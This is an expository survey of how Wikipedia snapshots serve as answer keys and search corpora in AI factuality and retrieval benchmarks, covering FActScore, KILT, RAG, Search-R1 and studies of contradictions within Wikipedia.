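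Contrary to their first assumption, Min and colleagues found that about 70% of the disagreements between annotators involved facts whose support is debatable. Some depend on the meaning of a word. Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, and annotators disagreed on whether this made him "a producer". They also disagreed on whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor, as the title of his Wikipedia article says. Others depend on how strictly annotators read the text. PerplexityAI's output included the claim that a building was the first in Edmonton with a certificate from LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, but according to Wikipedia it was the first to reach LEED Gold. In 16% of the disagreements, the article did not state the fact but made it very likely, and in 21% the statement was a matter of opinion.

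Most of the rest, another 21%, were plain mistakes. In 5%, Wikipedia was inconsistent, for example about whether the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009. In another 5%, annotators confused people with similar names.

The instructions could not settle all such cases, and some of the rules go beyond the ordinary meaning of support. If a biography says that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced but not that they remarried, annotators should label the divorce "not supported" because it misleads the reader. This rule is sensible for an editor, but it means the human labels mix support with relevance and fairness, and an automated check limited to "True or False?" is unlikely to reproduce them.

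### How the automatic version works

Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator to avoid paying for human labels each time. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, a search tool selects five Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) for each fact, and a language model then answers "True" or "False" for each one.

All five passages come from the article about the person in the prompt, but human annotators had instructions to explore Wikipedia widely. The program therefore cannot find the sentence that places Zamfir Arbore on the staff of *Românul*, because that sentence appears only in the newspaper's article. The restriction helps exclude passages about other people with the same name, but it makes the test narrower than the definition, which accepts support from anywhere in the source.

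The passages come from a Wikipedia snapshot dated 1 April 2023, around the time the annotators finished. The released software still uses this snapshot by default, so anyone who runs it unchanged grades today's models against a copy more than three years old.

Min and colleagues compared several ways of checking the facts. They used two language models as checkers, ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA (a small open model trained to follow instructions). They also tried a gap-filling method, which hides each token of a fact in turn and estimates how likely a model that draws on a body of text is to fill the gap correctly. The program accepts the fact if the average likelihood is high enough. A combined version accepts a fact only if both the language model and the gap-filling method accept it.

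The table shows how many points each estimate was above or below the human score.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inst-LLaMA, no passages | +7.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages | +14.1 | +17.1 | +0.1 |
| Gap-filling alone | +14.8 | +13.7 | +1.4 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages and gap-filling | −1.4 | +0.4 | −9.9 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | +39.6 | +31.7 | +3.3 |
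| ChatGPT with passages | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages and gap-filling | −5.2 | −4.7 | −8.7 |

Without passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT accepted about 90% of the facts in its own biographies, whereas people accepted 58%. It was just as lenient with InstructGPT's biographies, so the problem was not confined to checking its own work. Providing the passages corrected most of this leniency.

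The paper's abstract reports an error rate below 2%, but achieving it requires using the most accurate checker for each system, which can only be identified with human labels. Any single checker used for all three systems is off by at least 6.8 points on at least one of them. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice varies and recommend running two versions, ChatGPT with passages and Inst-LLaMA with passages and gap-filling. Both ranked the three systems in the same order as the annotators did.

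### How a good average can hide bad labels

An estimate can match the human score even if the program and the annotators reject different facts. If each rejects 400 facts out of 1,000, both scores are 60%, however little the two sets of rejected facts overlap.

Min and colleagues measured the overlap in facts marked not supported with F1, the harmonic mean that SQuAD uses for shared words. On ChatGPT's biographies, Inst-LLaMA with passages and gap-filling came within 0.4 points of the human score, but its F1 was only 70.5. In the example with 1,000 facts, an F1 of 70.5 would mean that the two sets had 282 facts in common. The program would have rejected 118 supported facts and accepted 118 unsupported ones, so nearly a quarter of its labels would be wrong even though its average matched the human one exactly. On PerplexityAI's biographies, Inst-LLaMA with passages alone came within 0.1 points,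 with an F1 of 51.1.

ChatGPT with passages was better at judging individual facts, which makes it the better checker for highlighting errors in a text. Its F1 on ChatGPT's biographies was 80.2, but it overestimated their score by 6.8 points because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. Wrong labels matter less for ranking models, provided that the mistakes cancel to a similar degree for every model. The mistakes did not cancel this way for PerplexityAI, whose score was 9.9 points too low under the checker that had worked best on the other two models.

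The main cause of the wrong labels was missing evidence. In a sample of 30 mistakes that ChatGPT made when given five passages, 70% involved facts that the passages neither directly supported nor contradicted. For instance, showing that an actor did not appear in a film may require reading the whole article. In another 17%, the other passages distracted the model from the right one. In only 3% did the model have the right passage, avoid distraction, and still give the wrong label.

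### What a high score leaves out

FActScore measures precision but not recall, which is how much of the important information a text includes. A biography of Mary I of England can consist entirely of supported facts and still omit how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

Min and colleagues ran the two recommended checkers on biographies of 500 new people written by 12 language models. When the checker was ChatGPT with passages, the open models Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 13B scored 46.6% and 47.7%. But Vicuna's biographies averaged 50.9 facts and Alpaca's only 16.6, so they contained about 24 and eight supported facts respectively. Vicuna also declined 23% of the prompts, which did not lower its score, while Alpaca answered them all. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the score with the abstention rate and the average number of facts.

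Unlike the formula, the released software by default lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten facts, which is roughly two sentences. Users can turn this penalty off. The software detects abstentions only if the user asks it to, and recognising them may require a rule tailored to the model. Two teams could therefore get different scores for the same biographies without either making a mistake.

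### Contradiction and silence get the same label

Unlike FEVER, FActScore has no separate label for claims that Wikipedia does not address. Annotators were instructed to mark a fact as not supported if they could not verify it in Wikipedia, and not to use other sources or their own knowledge.

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts to see why they were unsupported. In 43%, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In another 23%, finding the error required reading a whole page, often because the page did not mention the claim, as with Kang Ji-hwan's donations. About 17% were subjective statements, many copied from Wikipedia itself. For example, PerplexityAI repeated a journalist's praise of Boseman as if it were fact. Annotation errors made up another 10%.

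The effect of Wikipedia's gaps on the score depends on how many true facts it leaves out. Min and colleagues thought the problem was small because they found support elsewhere on the web for only three of 30 facts about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) suggests that it can be larger. It used the same checker to compare claims from biographies with web search results and with each person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that the articles did. Web support does not prove that a claim is true, and the checker sometimes accepted bare song titles as supported claims. Still, the choice of source affected how models ranked. FactGRPO, one of the training methods tested, scored below the base model when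 the source was the web and significantly above it when the source was Wikipedia.

*It's All Training* (2026) uses a variant of FActScore in which a language model labels each fact supported, contradicted or inconclusive, but the score is still the number of supported facts divided by the total. A model with 60% of its facts supported therefore scores 60% whether the Wikipedia article contradicts the other 40% or does not mention them. Publishing the share of contradicted facts alongside the score would show the difference without further labeling.

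### The "human" biographies came from Wikipedia

The larger test also included a human baseline, and Min and colleagues concluded that all 12 models were substantially less factual than humans. They took the human-written biographies from DBpedia, a database that programs extract from Wikipedia, rather than asking people to write new ones. Of each article's prose, DBpedia keeps only the introduction, up to the first heading, which it calls the abstract.

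The human baseline was therefore almost certainly a set of Wikipedia introductions, which the program checked against the articles they came from. If both copies of Wikipedia dated from the same day and the program made no mistakes, the introductions would score 100%. Any shortfall would come mainly from the program's errors or from edits made between the two copies, so the baseline is a useful test of the program. It does not show how accurate a person would be writing from memory or from other books. DBpedia had no biography for 11% of the 500 people, and Min and colleagues counted these as human abstentions.

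The models' low scores do not depend on this baseline, but the claim that models fall short of humans should be reworded to state that Wikipedia supported less of the models' text than of its own introductions.

### When a biography combines two people

FActScore checks each fact separately, so it can give a perfect score to a biography that is false as a whole. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked Llama-2-13b-chat about Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has articles on two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man in American football who died in 1970. The model combined them into one man with the swimmer's birth date and the other Hanley's date of death. Wikipedia supports each fact in one article or the other, so the biography scores 100%.

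Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best matches each group and checks the group against that article alone. The score is still the share of facts that are supported. In the Hanley biography, all the facts belong to a single group, so those about the other man no longer count as supported.

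Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people in Wikipedia, and gave five models passages from a 2018 snapshot as sources for writing biographies. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models using both methods.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

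Llama scores higher than Tulu, another open model, on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied the passages more closely, which made its individual facts more likely to be correct, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between people. ChatGPT usually avoided mixing people up by writing a separate biography for each one.

The gap would be smaller for ordinary names, since the names in this experiment were chosen to cause confusion. It also depends on which Wikipedia pages count as support. The annotators could accept any page, as the definition allows, but the original program searches only the article named in the prompt. The program should therefore reject most facts about a namesake as long as the user specifies which Hanley is meant, so the flaw is more serious in the definition than in the software.

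Chiang and Lee also automated their method, but the automatic version detects less of the mixing. It gave Llama a D-FActScore of 86.4%, eight points higher than the annotators did. D-FActScore also can't detect false connections between true facts about one subject. If a text claimed that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, D-FActScore would count both facts as correct.

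### Replacing the original checkers

In January 2024 OpenAI withdrew the version of InstructGPT that FActScore used to split texts into facts, so nobody can now repeat the original procedure exactly. Chiang and Lee got almost the same results in their own experiment when they used ChatGPT for the splitting, but OpenAI can change or withdraw ChatGPT too.

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the program so that either step can use any compatible open model. Lage and Ostermann tested four models against the original human annotations. Google's Gemma was the best checker overall, and its scores differed from the human ones by 6.3, 1.7 and 4.2 points on the three systems. Olmo, whose developers also publish its training data, was nearly as good as Gemma at splitting texts but was a poor checker because it accepted far too many facts. Lage and Ostermann therefore chose Olmo for splitting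 and Gemma for checking.

They ran this combination on the biographies that ten language models had written for the original study. The table compares seven of the results with those from the two original checkers.

| Model | ChatGPT with passages | Inst-LLaMA with passages and gap-filling | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 50.1% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6% | 46.3% | 37.1% |
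| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 41.7% | 35.9% |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7% | 40.3% | 30.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9% | 36.9% | 29.1% |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3% | 16.3% | 9.2% |

OpenFActScore's results correlate above 0.99 with each of the other two columns. A correlation this high is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to fairly strong, and it is little evidence that the method can separate models with close scores, such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which the original checkers rank differently.

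FActScores should be compared only if they come from the same version of the program and the same model split the text. GPT-4's score falls from 73.1% to 50.1% on the same biographies from one version to the other, a larger difference than the one between GPT-4 and Alpaca 65B in any column. The new splitting step is a likely cause, because when Lage and Ostermann tested Gemma as a checker on the annotated data, its score for ChatGPT was within two points of the human score.

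## What happens when Wikipedia is also the text a system searches?

FActScore looks up a model's claims in Wikipedia after the model has finished writing. Many other tests let the model search Wikipedia before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The score then depends on both the copy of Wikipedia the model searches and the copy from which the dataset's builders took the gold answers.

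### From a snapshot to an answer

In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues built the corpus that much later work still uses. They started from the English Wikipedia snapshot of 20 December 2018 and removed tables, lists, disambiguation pages and infoboxes (the panels that summarise an article's key facts). They cut the remaining text into 21,015,324 separate passages of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each.

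The next step is to index the passages. One neural network turns each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, and a second network does the same for the question. The similarity of a question *q* and a passage *p* is the dot product of their vectors:

sim(*q*, *p*) = *E*<sub>Q</sub>(*q*) · *E*<sub>P</sub>(*p*)

Training adjusts both networks so that a question scores higher with a passage that answers it than with other passages. A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so the program can compute all 21 million vectors in advance. When a question arrives, the program finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and gives them to a model that uses them to answer.

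Vectors can match a question to a passage that uses different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of someone asking who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is, when the useful passage calls Sauron a "villain". On Natural Questions, the 20 passages with the closest vectors included the answer for 78.4% of the questions, compared with 59.1% for the top 20 from BM25, a standard word-matching method. BM25 did better on SQuAD, 68.8% to 63.2%, probably because SQuAD's questions share more words with their paragraphs.

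Datasets used different versions of Wikipedia, so testing one system on several of them meant indexing several copies. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus et al., 2020) moved eleven datasets onto a single snapshot from 1 August 2019, which has 5.9 million articles. The datasets include FEVER, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and cover five tasks, from fact checking to conversation. *SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that splitting this snapshot into 100-word chunks produces 22,220,793 passages.

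To move an example to the 2019 Wikipedia snapshot, a program found the original page there and looked for the text that best matched the original evidence. It measured the match with BLEU, which scores shared words and phrases from 0 to 1. Petroni and colleagues dropped test and development examples that scored below 0.5, which removed 18% of them on average, excluding the task of linking names to articles. For Natural Questions, they also paid annotators to check whether the snapshot could answer each question, and removed about 8%.

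### What preparation removes

In *Pre-processing Matters! Improved Wikipedia Corpora for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Tamber, Pradeep and Lin (2023) rebuilt the 2018 corpus from the same snapshot. Their copy had 5.6 million articles, while the original had 3.2 million. They attribute the difference to articles of fewer than 100 words, which the original apparently left out. Many of these are probably about obscure subjects, about which a model has little knowledge of its own.

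They then replaced the 100-word passages, which often break off mid-sentence, with overlapping passages of six or eight whole sentences. They also restored the tables, infoboxes and lists as text. For example, a row in a table of academics became "Name: George Alfred Barnard, Relationship: Lecturer, Discipline: Mathematics", followed by the remaining columns.

The table shows how often a system of the same design, trained separately on each corpus, gave an answer that exactly matched a gold answer.

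| Corpus | Articles | Passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, 100 words | 5.6 million | 24.0 million | 51.1% | 70.4% |
| Text only, eight sentences | 5.6 million | 25.6 million | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| With tables, infoboxes and lists, eight sentences | 6.1 million | 57.1 million | 55.0% | 72.3% |

Better preparation of the Wikipedia text raised the score on Natural Questions by almost four points. About half of the gain came from the new passages and half from the restored material. On TriviaQA, only the restored material helped. Tamber and colleagues suggest that the results differ because only Natural Questions took its answers from Wikipedia.

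How Wikipedia's text is prepared also affects which of its errors a system can retrieve. Removing tables would leave the false sentence about the *Kick* director's awards but delete the table that contradicts it. It would also delete the false date of the Châtellerault title, which was in a table.

### The closed loop

When a system answers Natural Questions by searching Wikipedia, its answers are graded against the same source it searches. An annotator marked each answer on a Wikipedia page, and Karpukhin and colleagues trained their retriever on passages from those pages. The system searches a snapshot that normally contains the same page, and the grader compares its answer with the annotator's. If the page has a wrong date, both the annotator and the system can copy it, and the system's answer is then marked correct.

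KILT requires the evidence for every example to be in the Wikipedia snapshot that systems search. Petroni and colleagues left unanswerable questions for later work because they considered the task hard enough without them. But the filter used to meet this requirement favours examples whose evidence hardly changed between two versions of Wikipedia, and it compares wording rather than facts. In FEVER, the evidence is usually a sentence. If an editor corrected one year in the middle of a 20-word sentence, the old and new versions would have a BLEU score of about 0.86, so the example would stay in the test with the new sentence as evidence and the old verdict as its label.

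A system that can search only Wikipedia rarely has to weigh one source against another. Someone searching the web for the date Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve might find one date on Wikipedia and another on History.com, and have to decide which to trust. The system will normally find only one date, and if the gold answer also comes from Wikipedia, it can copy that date and be marked correct.

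Petroni and colleagues added a stricter score to check how a system reached its answer. It gives a point only if the answer is right and the system ranked the annotated Wikipedia page first, or ranked both annotated pages in the top two for a HotpotQA question. They tested RAG, a model whose developers trained its search and answering parts together. RAG answered 44.4% of Natural Questions correctly but got only 32.7% on the stricter score. On HotpotQA, the figure fell from 27.0% to 3.2%.

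The stricter rule is sometimes unfair, because another page may contain the same fact. When annotators looked for alternatives, the average number of acceptable pages per Natural Questions example rose from 1 to 1.57. Still, the large drop on HotpotQA suggests that RAG often answered without finding both pages. BART, a language model with no search tool, labeled 78.9% of KILT's FEVER claims correctly, not far below RAG's 86.3%. Guessing between the two labels would get about half of the claims right if the labels were balanced, so BART clearly got many of its correct answers from memory or from clues in the claims' wording.

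### Who is the president of Peru?

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that introduced RAG, shows how closely such a system follows its snapshot. The researchers built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from the December 2018 copy, then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The right answer is Pedro Pablo Kuczynski with the older index and Martín Vizcarra with the newer one, because Kuczynski resigned in March 2018 and Vizcarra succeeded him.

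The full test covered 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates.

| | Graded against 2016 leaders | Graded against 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **Searching the 2016 index** | 70% | 4% |
| **Searching the 2018 index** | 12% | 68% |

The researchers present this as an advantage, since replacing the index updates the system without retraining. The result also shows that the answer key and the corpus have to come from about the same time. Vizcarra left office in November 2020, so both answers are now false. A test that pairs the 2018 corpus with gold answers from the same period would still give a point for "Vizcarra" and mark the current president's name wrong.

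### Agents that learn to search the 2018 snapshot

The systems above search once and then answer. A search agent is a language model that decides what to look up, reads the results and searches again if necessary. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to success. The agents could search only the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot.

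To answer a two-step question, such as where the director of *Gigli* was born, the agent writes some reasoning and then a search query between special markers. A program detects the markers, fetches the three closest passages and adds them to the agent's text. Once the agent has the director's name, it can search for his birthplace. It continues until it gives a final answer or reaches a step limit.

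The reward depends only on the final answer:

*r* = EM(*a*<sub>pred</sub>, *a*<sub>gold</sub>)

The reward follows SQuAD's exact-match rule, giving 1 for a match with the gold answer and 0 otherwise. It doesn't check whether the retrieved passages support the answer. An agent that ignores its search results and recalls the gold answer from memory gets the same reward as one that found the evidence. If a passage correctly contradicts the gold answer, the rule rewards the agent for disregarding the passage.

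Training also skips the retrieved passages when it updates the model, so the agent learns to write queries and answers rather than reproduce Wikipedia's text. When the updates included those passages, the larger model's average score was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

Jin and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on those two datasets and five others. The table gives the larger model's exact-match results on four datasets and its average over all seven.

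| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | PopQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly, no search | 13.4% | 18.3% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 29.7% | 24.2% | 20.2% | 8.3% | 27.6% |
| One search, no extra training | 34.9% | 29.9% | 39.2% | 5.8% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 43.3% | 45.7% | 19.6% | 43.1% |

The paper's headline figure of a 41% improvement is the relative gain between the last two rows, which is 12.7 points in absolute terms. The one-search system was not trained on these datasets, so part of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer the grader accepts. The 15.5-point gain over the model that had reinforcement learning but no search is a better measure of the value of searching.

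Jin and colleagues call the five datasets they did not train on out-of-domain. The questions differ, and MuSiQue's require several steps, but the agent answers all of them from the same encyclopedia, so the results do not show how it would handle sources that vary in quality. Jin and colleagues also cite the need for up-to-date information as a motivation, although their corpus was more than six years old when the paper appeared in March 2025.

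### Questions with missing evidence

The 2018 corpus lacks many of the articles behind the questions that researchers use with it. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the corpus with the supporting documents listed in HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, another dataset of multi-step questions, and found that 295,331 of the documents were missing. The short articles that Tamber and colleagues noticed may account for some of them. Of the 9,000 questions that Zhao and colleagues used for training, 3,321 had evidence that no search could find.

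Such questions may harm training. The training method has the agent attempt each question several times and compares the attempts, so the agent learns nothing from a question if its attempts all fail or all succeed. When Zhao and colleagues retrained Search-R1, the agent answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once. It was right on every attempt for 831 of these and on only some attempts for the other 866. Those 866 are almost a tenth of the training questions, and training on them may have rewarded the agent for lucky guesses or good recall instead of good searching.

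Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents and retrained agents with four methods. Search-R1 rewards only the final answer, while the other three also try to credit individual steps. Training on the repaired corpus raised the average score by two to six points, depending on the method. When they instead removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, agents trained on the original and repaired corpora scored within about one point of each other, which is good evidence that the missing documents caused the earlier difference.

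Repairing the corpus also moved Search-R1 from third place to first, so a team that tested only on the original corpus could easily have picked the wrong method. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus matters more than the choice of training method. That may be slightly too strong, since the four methods differed by almost five points on one model in the paper's main comparison.

The repair also makes the evaluation more circular, because the added documents are the ones that the datasets list as evidence, for validation questions as well as training questions. The new corpus therefore fits these answer keys better than an ordinary copy of Wikipedia would, and higher scores on it are weak evidence of how well a system would search a collection that nobody has adjusted to the questions.

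### What newer systems search

Several 2026 systems changed how an agent searches but kept the old text. *Agentic-R* (2026) uses the December 2018 snapshot and Search-R1's training method, and alternates between training the agent and training its retriever. *GrepSeek* (2026) has the agent use text-search commands to look for exact phrases in a file of 21 million passages from 2018. *Dr-DCI* (2026) stores the corpus as 20 million separate files, has the agent gather several hundred at a time into a smaller collection, and reports an average accuracy of 63.0%. Search-R1 remains a standard point of comparison. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, aims for its own agent to beat the published 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1.

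Other researchers have replaced Wikipedia as the text that systems search. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) applies Search-R1's method to 16 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes one of its comparison systems, ZeroSearch, which trains an agent without a search engine. A language model simulates the search results, and their quality gradually declines so that the agent has to reason harder. This exposes the agent to unreliable text, which the Wikipedia setup rarely does, but invented documents may be unreliable in different ways from real ones.

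Xiong and Zhang also searched Wikipedia, but used a newer snapshot, from 1 June 2026. Their corpus has 7,189,602 articles split into 10,837,506 passages. The target passage length is 1,536 tokens, many times longer than a 100-word passage, and the text keeps tables and section headings. An agent can search by keyword, vector or both, and can open a whole article.

### Why researchers freeze the corpus

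The main argument for a frozen corpus is that other researchers can repeat the experiment. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that on the live web, an outside company controls which pages an agent can find, how they rank and what the previews contain, and that all of these change. The paper instead tests agents on a fixed collection of 25,587,229 Wikipedia documents. Petroni and colleagues say a shared snapshot also lets researchers compare results across tasks and reuse an index that takes a lot of computation to build.

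This argument supports freezing the text, but the frozen text doesn't have to be Wikipedia. *RAVine* (2025) uses a fixed collection of 10,960,555 web documents, also to keep the right answers stable. Experiments on it are as repeatable as those on the 2018 snapshot, and an agent may find pages that disagree. Somebody then has to decide which page is right, which is a disadvantage compared with Wikipedia-based datasets, where the answer is already marked.

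Freezing a snapshot is also not enough to make results comparable. *HALT* (2026) tests agents on what it calls the full Wikipedia 2018 corpus, but it counts about 7.9 million passages and cites the KILT paper, whose snapshot is from 2019. Karpukhin and colleagues' corpus has 21 million passages, so two papers can both report results on "Wikipedia 2018" after searching different collections. Xiong and Zhang argue that researchers should also publish how they split the text, what the search tool returns and how many steps an agent may take. In their tests with a limit of 20 rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model submitted an answer to only 68% of MuSiQue's questions, so a higher limit might well have raised its score.

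Updating the corpus creates a different problem if the questions stay the same. Xiong and Zhang pair their June 2026 snapshot with six existing datasets, including HotpotQA and PopQA, whose gold answers are years older. Their model grader accepts paraphrases, and on a sample of 300 HotpotQA questions it scored GPT-5.4 at 87.7%, compared with 63.4 on word overlap. However, the grader is told to reject any answer that contradicts the gold one. If an article's answer has changed since the dataset was built, an agent that accurately reports the current text will be marked wrong.

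## How accurate and consistent is Wikipedia?

Any test that uses a copy of Wikipedia as its answer key inherits that copy's mistakes. How many mistakes reviewers find depends on what they compare the articles with.

For about five years, the infobox in Wikipedia's article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave the building 70 floors, while the introduction gave it 67. The Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer, in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025), traced the 70 to an edit from 2020 that was apparently vandalism. Readers who compared the two numbers could tell that at least one was wrong, but not which. If the same edit had also changed the introduction to 70, the article would have been consistent but still wrong. Readers can check which number the cited sources support, but that doesn't establish how many floors the building has. Even outside sources disagree,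 since a register of tall buildings gives 67 and New York's planning department gives 66.

How often Wikipedia contradicts itself, how often its cited sources support its claims, and how often those claims are false are separate measurements, so one rate cannot substitute for another.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a program that searches Wikipedia for anything that contradicts a given fact. CLAIRE writes a search query, retrieves 15 passages, and uses what it has found to choose its next action, for up to ten steps. It can also get an explanation of a technical term or gather details that distinguish two people with the same name. It then scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and a person reads the evidence and decides whether it is.

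CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 atomic facts drawn at random from the November 2024 snapshot, and people confirmed 23 of the 44 as real contradictions. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. Within that margin, between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts across the English Wikipedia would conflict with another passage.

Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound on the rate of contradictions because CLAIRE may have missed some. But a sample of 700 can also overstate the rate by chance, so the data support only "at least 1.6%".

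The number of contradictions CLAIRE misses is hard to estimate. The best evidence comes from WikiCollide, a set of 955 Wikipedia facts that the researchers and hired annotators labeled consistent or inconsistent. On the half reserved for testing, CLAIRE's accuracy was 69.3% and its F1 was 69.6. These figures imply that it caught about 168 of the 196 inconsistent facts and wrongly flagged about 119 of the 282 consistent ones. If it caught the same proportion in the random sample, the true rate of inconsistent facts would be nearer 3.8%. However, CLAIRE probably catches a smaller proportion than this test suggests, because the annotators worked from evidence that CLAIRE had gathered. If its searches didn't find a contradiction, the annotators probably labeled the fact consistent, and the miss didn't lower CLAIRE's score.

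Many of CLAIRE's false alarms come from mistaking harmless differences for contradictions. It may flag a rounded number, or treat the Japanese album title *DoriMusu 1* and its English equivalent, *Dreams 1*, as different names. People have trouble with such cases too. One article converts the five-cent New York subway fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 money, and another converts it to $1.70. The annotators did not count this as a contradiction, because the $2 might be a rounded figure.

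Annotators labeled 34.7% of the facts in WikiCollide inconsistent, but this rate is a poor guide to how common contradictions are in Wikipedia because the researchers had filtered for suspicious facts. They started with 89,300 facts from articles on Wikipedia's list of vital topics and used a simple program to discard any for which it found no conflicting evidence. This left 1,880 facts, or 2.1%, which is less than the 3.3% that people confirmed as inconsistent in the random sample. Vital articles may contain fewer contradictions than average, since editors give them priority. If they don't, the filter, which Semnani and colleagues describe as permissive, must have discarded many real contradictions.

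More than half of WikiCollide's contradictions (54.7%) involve numbers, and 23.0% are differences of a single unit. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth year as 1902, which would make him 34. Another article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC, while a list dated it to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. These contradictions are a problem for benchmarks because their builders favor questions about dates and quantities.

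The contradiction rate differs from the error rate because when two statements conflict, one of them may well be true, as with Costa's birth year. If every contradiction paired one true statement with one false one, about half of the 23 facts with confirmed contradictions would be false, or 1.6% of the sample. The full error rate would also include errors that no other passage contradicts, which CLAIRE cannot find.

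Semnani and colleagues also report rates by subject, which do not fit the overall rate of 3.3%. They give 5.6% for mathematics, 9.4% for technology, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 16.9% for everyday life and 17.7% for history. The paper's appendix describes the claims behind these rates as "potentially inconsistent", which suggests that the rates count what CLAIRE flagged rather than what people confirmed. That would explain only part of the difference, because CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of the whole sample. The appendix does not say how many facts each subject contributed, and with only 44 flags overall, a difference of two or three could change a subject's rate considerably.

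The appendix's examples raise another doubt because they are set against historical evidence, with no conflicting Wikipedia passage named. They include the claims that the Ottoman Empire first developed explosive shells for naval warfare in 1640 and that London's population doubled between 1800 and 1820. History may well have more contradictions than mathematics, but the 17.7% figure doesn't establish what share of Wikipedia's historical facts are wrong.

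The same method gave higher rates for two benchmarks built from Wikipedia.

| What Semnani and colleagues checked | Share that Wikipedia also contradicts |
|---|---|
| Random facts from Wikipedia | 3.3% ± 1.7 |
| AmbigQA questions with their gold answers | 4.0% ± 1.1 |
| FEVEROUS claims labeled Supports | 7.3% ± 0.5 |

The difference between AmbigQA and Wikipedia as a whole is within the margin of error, but the FEVEROUS figure is clearly higher, possibly because a FEVEROUS claim can contain several facts. If each fact had a 3.3% chance of conflicting with something else in Wikipedia, a claim with two facts would have a chance of about 6.5%. An annotator who had opened a different article could have labeled the affected claims Refutes. Errors at this rate may not change which model ranks first, because they may lower every model's score by about the same amount.

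### Contradictions that editors have tagged

Contradictions between articles can last for years because an editor working on one article may never read the other. Semnani and colleagues asked eight experienced editors to look for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and in another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE.

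An editor who notices a contradiction but cannot resolve it can add a tag to warn readers. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected about 1,200 articles that carried such tags in February 2024, far fewer than the millions of conflicting facts that CLAIRE's results imply. They examined 261 tags by reading the articles and, where necessary, the editing history and the editors' discussions, and found only 130 valid. Some of the others may have been outdated, since an editor can correct a sentence and forget to remove the tag.

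Hou and colleagues used the valid tags to write 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages and an answer from each. In one case, Wikipedia stated both that two monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse and that three do. About a third of the contradictions are less obvious. For instance, one passage gives the number of survivors from the sinking of the *Lusitania*, but a reader must subtract 1,195 from 1,959 in the other passage to see that the two disagree.

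Hou and colleagues then gave five language models both passages and asked the question. To be correct, a model had to report both answers and make clear that they conflict. On the 48 questions that people graded, GPT-4 did this 6.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B 10.4%. They usually gave one of the answers or favoured it over the other. When prompted to watch for contradictions, Llama improved to 43.8% but GPT-4 only to 10.4%. Developers have since replaced all five models, so current systems may do much better, but the grading problem remains. If a benchmark records "two monks" as its only gold answer, a model that picks one passage is marked right or wrong by chance, and a model that correctly reports the conflict may get no credit.

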